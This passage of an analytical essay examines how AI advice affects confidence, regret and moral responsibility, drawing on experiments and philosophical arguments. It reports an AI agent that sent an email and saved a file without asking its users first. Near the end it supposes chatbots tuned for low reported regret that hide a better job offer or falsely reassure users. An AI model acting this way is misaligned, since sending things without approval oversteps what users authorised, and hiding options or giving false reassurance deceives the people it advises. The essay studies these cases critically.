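The figure of about 51% assumes that the AI was wrong on half the puzzles, which is roughly what the researchers arranged. At that error rate, access to AI improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points but raised confidence by nearly 12 points. People who happened to get more puzzles with wrong AI answers were not significantly less confident.

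In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2 when they could use the AI and 77.5 on one puzzle where they couldn't, and it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. So having access to AI raised confidence, but the results don't show that accepting a wrong answer in itself does. Participants in the first experiment rated their confidence only once, after all seven puzzles, so their ratings can't be tied to particular answers.

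Shaw and Nave didn't measure regret, but a participant who confidently answers "10 cents" and never learns the right answer has no reason to regret asking the AI. In most experiments on regret, such as the one about the market analysis, participants know that the choice turned out badly. Real users of AI advice often never find out, so bad advice probably causes less regret in practice than in those experiments.

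Even when people learn something about the outcome, extra confidence in their choice could lower their scores on the Decision Regret Scale, whether or not the chatbot was right. But participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't have to live with their answers for long, and confidence about a puzzle may fade much faster than confidence about a decision such as moving to Toronto.

Wrong AI advice can also raise people's confidence while clearly making them worse off. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the AI's right answers made up for its wrong ones, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. When no money was at stake, they were more confident than people without AI and answered more questions, but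 got fewer right.

The engineer's equivalent of answering "I don't know" would be to ask the Toronto firm for another month, or to visit in February before she signs anything. If a fluent recommendation makes her feel that she already knows enough, she may do neither and miss what she could have learned.

People resist wrong answers more when they have a reason to check them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. Because they received both payment and feedback, it isn't clear which one helped. Someone deciding about a job or a marriage has a lot at stake but rarely gets quick feedback.

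### Regret about an agent that didn't ask

Regret can also be high when nothing has gone wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send messages and run commands on a computer. Each student gave it five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated it on 1-to-5 scales after each task.

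| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email's content was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without permission, even though it acted competently. Eight students also reported surprise that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although they found the schedule useful.

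The evidence for regret is weaker than the name suggests. The students never rated their regret; the researchers inferred it from written comments. Many of these answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of the task, and people tend to answer such a question with complaints. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself. The students had also been instructed to have the agent write and send the email. One admitted telling it to do so but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

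Much of this seems closer to alarm or resentment than to regret in the usual sense, because the students weren't comparing the email with a better one they could have sent. Some may have felt careless for letting the agent act unsupervised, which would count as self-blame for how they decided under decision justification theory. Others blamed the agent's design.

Whatever the best name for it, the students' feeling was about authorisation, and it could easily mislead someone who used regret to judge an agent's work. If a company asked these students whether they regretted letting OpenClaw handle the email, many might say yes, although the email was mostly fine. Fewer might report regret about an agent that wrote worse emails but always asked before sending them.

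The problem seems to arise mainly when an AI acts rather than advises. When the agent compared internship offers, a task much like the engineer's question to her chatbot, the students trusted it more and felt much less need for it to ask first. They could ignore its recommendation. High stakes alone didn't cause concern, since the students were also relaxed about the check on their assignment, where a mistake could have meant handing in the wrong file. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email caused concern because it reached another person and couldn't be taken back, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

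If the engineer let an agent decide on her job offers and it accepted the Toronto offer without showing her the letter, she might be furious even if she would have signed it herself. In a survey that week, she would report high regret about a move that could turn out very well for her. Asking her to approve the letter first would prevent most of that regret, and she would still end up in Toronto. She would also find it harder to blame the agent if the move went badly, because she had approved it herself.

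## Whether relief from responsibility is itself a benefit

The engineer loses something by being unable to blame the agent only if blaming it would have helped her. Anyone who contrasts helping people with merely shifting their responsibility assumes that relief from responsibility doesn't count as help. But someone who stops lying awake over a decision seems better off in at least one way, and some philosophers think that relieving people of responsibility can be a good reason to hand a decision to a machine.

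### Danaher's argument

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Most philosophers who write about such gaps want to close them or deny that they exist. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should welcome some of them:

1. Some choices are tragic. A person has two moral obligations, can't meet both, and neither cancels the other. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients fails the other whatever she does.
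2. Tragic choices can leave whoever makes them with lasting guilt, shame and regret.
3. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences.
4. Handing it to another person moves the burden to that person. Danaher's example is the people who review offensive posts for Facebook.
5. Present-day machines feel no distress, so handing the choice to one removes the burden instead of moving it.
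6. This works only if nobody then holds the person who handed over the choice responsible for the result, so people have to accept a responsibility gap.

Some philosophers dispute the first step because they hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Others say she should compare the consequences, such as the years of healthy life each patient could expect, and that the weaker duty then disappears.

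Danaher answers with the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that conflicting duties are like conflicting desires, because the one a person doesn't act on remains. A man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York may still long for New York after he goes to Aruba. Conflicting beliefs are different. If he believes he got married on a Friday and then finds out it was a Saturday, nothing remains of the old belief. Danaher adds that the argument would hold even if real dilemmas didn't exist, because people who can't tell which duty matters more would still feel the burden.

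A doctor who can save only one of two patients may be certain that she saved the right one and still feel that she failed the other. This feeling differs somewhat from the regret that most researchers measure. She could score close to zero on the Decision Regret Scale, because she thinks the decision was right and would make it again. A machine that took over such decisions could therefore relieve a lot of distress without changing anyone's regret score.

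Danaher's example of the Facebook reviewers is less convincing, because the reviewers suffer largely from what they have to look at. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed the article for Jotwell, suggests similar arguments for drone operators and people who check police video. A machine could spare many of these workers distress even if their employer remained fully responsible for every decision, so the benefit doesn't depend on a responsibility gap.

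If relieving people of the burden were all that mattered, they could draw lots instead. Danaher accepts drawing lots in some cases, such as when three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two. But when a health service divides money among hospitals, the considerations aren't evenly balanced, and people want something that weighs them. Lots may also bring little relief, judging by the earlier finding that people are less willing to flip a coin for others than to delegate.

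The argument covers only a small part of what people ask chatbots, because Danaher limits it to tragic choices and to reliable machines that take the competing considerations into account. A choice between two mortgages isn't tragic. The engineer's choice would be tragic if her father needed both her company and the money she could earn in Toronto, because she would then fail him whether she left or stayed. But she took advice and signed the contract herself, whereas Danaher is writing about handing the choice over. The French parents whose doctors decided to limit their babies' life support are a closer match, although the burden moved to other people rather than to a machine.

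### Responsibility for the decision to delegate

Suppose hospital managers let a machine divide their budget among treatments, and the result is bad. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that the managers are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to use the machine. Danaher agrees that people can hold them responsible for that choice but denies that they remain fully responsible for the result.

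One reason is that delegating a choice and making it are separate acts. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field can be right to go to an arbitrator even if the arbitrator divides it badly. Danaher also thinks that people who understand how tragic a choice was should be slow to blame anyone for delegating it. The most radical reason is that nobody should have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine is involved.

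The farmers make a good case for delegation, but it depends heavily on the arbitrator. They can hand over the decision with a clear conscience because an arbitrator hears both sides and can be asked to justify the ruling. A chatbot is usually given only one side's account, and it has no position to lose if it rules badly.

The radical reason, that nobody should be responsible for tragic choices, applies even if the managers divide the budget themselves. They would deserve no blame then either, and the obvious remedy would be to stop blaming them. Danaher answers that people blame each other for such choices out of habit, and that machines might break the habit. Experiments give this prediction modest support at best. In the experiments by Steffel and Williams and by Leib and colleagues, participants left most of the responsibility with the person who had delegated the choice or followed the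 advice.

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps don't exist. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, describes the view that harm from AI always goes back to a careless or malicious developer or user. If that is right, a careless manager who feels relieved is more responsible than he thinks. But relief can also correct a mistake. Some of the American parents felt guilty about deaths they probably could not have prevented.

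### Being responsible without feeling it

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, defend some gaps for a different reason. They agree that guilt and punishment are bad for people, but they also think being responsible for wrongdoing makes a person's life worse, even if that person feels no guilt and nobody finds out.

Munch and colleagues ask readers to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of the two attacked the other, who only defended herself. The video is corrupted, neither remembers the fight, and nobody will ever know who started it. They think the parent should still hope, for Anna's sake, that Anna didn't start it.

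They apply this to a government choosing between human officials and an equally accurate AI to decide who gets financial aid. Both will wrongly refuse some applicants. If officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for a wrong. This gives the government a reason to prefer the AI, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Unlike Danaher's argument, this one applies to people who have no burden to lift. Munch and colleagues describe two recruiters who reject black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Replacing them with a machine would help the applicants. Munch and colleagues think it would also be good for the recruiters, because it would stop them from doing wrong.

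Munch and colleagues use a calculation to answer the objection that machines also take away people's credit for doing right. In their example, a person gains 10 points for a right decision and loses 10 for a wrong one. Someone who is right only 40% of the time loses an average of 2 points per decision (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10), and would do better to let a machine decide and score zero.

But by the same calculation, anyone who is usually right loses by delegating to a machine. A person who is right 80% of the time gains 6 points per decision on average and would give up that gain by delegating. Munch and colleagues also suggest that avoiding doing wrong can matter more than doing right. If a wrong decision lost a person 30 points instead of 10, they would need to be right more than 75% of the time to gain from deciding for themselves.

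The argument hardly applies to someone who takes advice. If the engineer made the decision herself, she is just as responsible as before, even if she feels that the chatbot decided. The argument also covers only wrongdoing. If Toronto is merely a worse place for her to live than Lisbon, she made a mistake but wronged nobody.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers commonly divide theories of well-being into three kinds, which differ on whether feeling relieved benefits a user who is otherwise no better off.

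Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Relief from responsibility removes pain, so they count it as a benefit. In the worked example, suppose the values measure how pleasant each city is for the engineer and each point of regret takes away one point of pleasure. If she chooses Toronto on her own, she is left with 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. If an adviser only halves her share of responsibility, she is left with 4 − 1.8 = 2.2, and a hedonist would call that gain of 1.8 points a large benefit.

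Hedonists may even have to approve of bad advice. If an adviser sent the engineer to Houston and cut her share to 0.2, her regret would be 1.2, leaving her with 0.8, more than she had after choosing Toronto on her own. However, one point of regret may matter much less than one point of pleasure. In Zeelenberg and colleagues' experiments, expected happiness had almost no relationship with regret once disappointment was held constant.

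On desire-based accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The engineer therefore benefited from handing the decision to the chatbot if she wanted not to make it herself. But if she only wanted to live wherever her family would be happiest, feeling relieved did not itself benefit her.

Some participants paid Freer and colleagues £1 to have someone else guess heads or tails. They got what they wanted if their aim was to avoid choosing, but wasted their money if they wanted a better guess. Some desire-based accounts count only what a person would want if well informed. The engineer might not want to hand over the decision if she knew that the chatbot's judgment was no better than hers, but an exhausted person who knew this might still want to.

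Objective-list accounts hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life, and many include pleasure. If pleasure is on the list, relief has some value, but the engineer may lose some control or achievement to get it. Munch and colleagues' view of Anna fits this kind of account, because they hold that her life is worse in a way she never notices.

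Relief is always a benefit according to hedonists, and sometimes a benefit according to the other two accounts. Researchers still have to measure it separately from how the choice turned out, because its weight differs across the three accounts.

### What relief can cost

Regret is unpleasant, but it can teach people to choose better. *The involvement of the orbitofrontal cortex in the experience of regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) used a gambling task to compare healthy people with patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. The healthy participants felt regret, learned from it and made choices to avoid more of it. The patients reported no regret and didn't anticipate the bad consequences of their choices.

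This suggests that people who can't feel regret miss a warning that helps others. The evidence is weaker for advice, because brain damage could impair regret and foresight separately, and a user who feels half as much regret isn't like a patient who feels none. Users can also learn to stop trusting the adviser. The investors in Chang and colleagues' study were quick to sell losing funds when they could blame the manager. But if the engineer only learns to distrust the chatbot, she may not notice that she underestimated how much she would miss her father, and could make the same mistake again.

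Feeling less responsible may also reduce pride. Li and colleagues found that people took less pleasure in stopping in time when a computer had played for them. Suppose the engineer makes ten decisions alone. Seven turn out well and bring 3 points of pride each, and three turn out badly and bring 5 points of regret each, so she ends up 6 points ahead. If advice halves both feelings and changes nothing else, she ends up only 3 points ahead, and even a hedonist would say the advice made her worse off. If only four had turned out well, she would have been 18 points behind alone and 9 behind with advice. In this example, relief helps only people whose decisions cause more regret than pride.

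Delegating a decision to an AI may not reduce the praise people get from others when it turns out well. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, after a good outcome, people who had let an algorithm answer for them received average rewards at least as large as those given to people who had used their own answers.

Relief from responsibility can also leave nobody to answer for a bad outcome. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that people experience a chatbot's advice as if it came from someone who understands them, although no person stands behind it. Responsibility is spread among the designers, the company, regulators and the user. Da Silva explains that people harmed in such a responsibility gap may find it hard to get an explanation, an apology or compensation. With personal advice, the user who feels relieved is often the person who needs these things. For example,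 if the engineer complains that the chatbot advised her to go to Toronto, the company that runs it can reply that she signed the contract herself.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to obscure one's own responsibility, so that others can't demand an account of what went wrong. Danaher replies that delegating tragic choices isn't agency laundering, because nobody ought to be responsible for such choices, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm. That reply doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot gives poor advice about an ordinary choice, because the company could have offered better advice.

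In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) is less worried about losing blame, arguing that blaming people often does harm and that AI doesn't threaten what is valuable in the practice, such as encouraging responsible behaviour. If so, a responsibility gap harms society less than most philosophers assume. But the engineer would still want someone to correct the chatbot before it advised the next person.

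Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, takes the opposite view, arguing that people lose something when an AI makes a grave decision about them, even if it decides correctly. A patient who can't get life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what the decision means for that patient's life and feels its weight. Susienka also argues that handing over such decisions degrades the people who should have made them, because they stop exercising their own moral judgement. Susienka accepts that some people, such as those who have suffered from biased courts, may reasonably prefer an AI.

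The argument is about judges, doctors and citizens, but it extends easily to families. The engineer's father might forgive her for leaving if he knew that she had agonised over it, but he might find that much harder if she told him that a chatbot had settled the question and she felt fine. Part of her relief would then come from something that hurt him, and no account of her own well-being would fully capture that harm.

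### Scoring a system on low regret

These disagreements matter in practice if a company chooses between versions of a chatbot by how little regret users report. The next table uses the same illustrative formula, with no self-blame. The version that hides information leads the engineer to believe Lisbon would have been worth only 5, when it would have been worth 8.

| Version of the chatbot | Where she goes | Value | Reported regret | Value minus regret |
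|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, she decides alone | Toronto | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gives better advice | Dublin | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Sounds authoritative and halves her responsibility share | Toronto | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Hides how good Lisbon would have been | Toronto | 4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The company would choose the version that hides information because it produces half as much regret as the version with better advice, although the engineer ends up in a worse city. On these numbers, even a hedonist would prefer better advice, because the last column includes how pleasant the engineer's life is as well as how little she regrets.

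Better advice is the only change in the table that clearly helps on all three accounts, assuming the engineer wants to live somewhere good and Dublin doesn't deprive her of something else on the list. An authoritative tone is harder to judge. Bertina and Shakeri cite researchers who argue that people can't directly see the quality of algorithmic advice, so they go by things like fluent language and a confident tone. A company can therefore make advice more reassuring without making it better.

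A hedonist would count the reassurance as help unless it led to worse decisions, for example because the engineer felt so sure that she didn't visit Toronto first. On a desire-based account, the reassurance helps if she wanted someone to tell her what to do and would still want that if she knew the confidence was only a matter of style. On an objective-list account that includes knowledge, it harms her in one way, because her comfort comes with a false belief about how strong the case for Toronto was.

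A chatbot can leave out options without deceiving anyone. If it drops twenty flats that the engineer could never afford, it just saves her time. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, notes that restricting choices can improve accuracy but can also undermine the overseer's moral responsibility. It warns against giving people pseudo-choices, which only look like real decisions. A chatbot would be doing something similar if it presented the engineer with Toronto and Houston but never mentioned the better offer in Dublin. She would feel that she had chosen, even though the chatbot had already ruled Dublin out.

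Danaher thinks an opaque machine is sometimes better, because one that spells out what each option sacrifices can make a tragic choice more painful. This makes most sense when the hidden options are no better than the one the person gets. It doesn't justify a company hiding a better offer from the engineer, which would leave her in a worse city and, on most objective lists, with less knowledge and less control over her life. Only a hedonist could say that hiding the offer helped her, and only if the regret it spared her outweighed everything she missed.

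A chatbot could lower regret in other ways. It could steer people away from change, even when it would make them happier. It could assure the engineer, whenever she came back with doubts, that Lisbon would have been worse. Or it could leave her with a false belief about the life she left, as happened to some of the Claude users.

A chatbot can also offer relief honestly. If Toronto and Lisbon looked equally good when the engineer asked, it could tell her so, remind her of the Dublin offer, and add that if the move goes badly, she will have no reason to blame herself for a choice nobody could have made with confidence. She would then blame herself less without believing anything false. On all three accounts, that would be help, unless she had some reason to want the self-blame.
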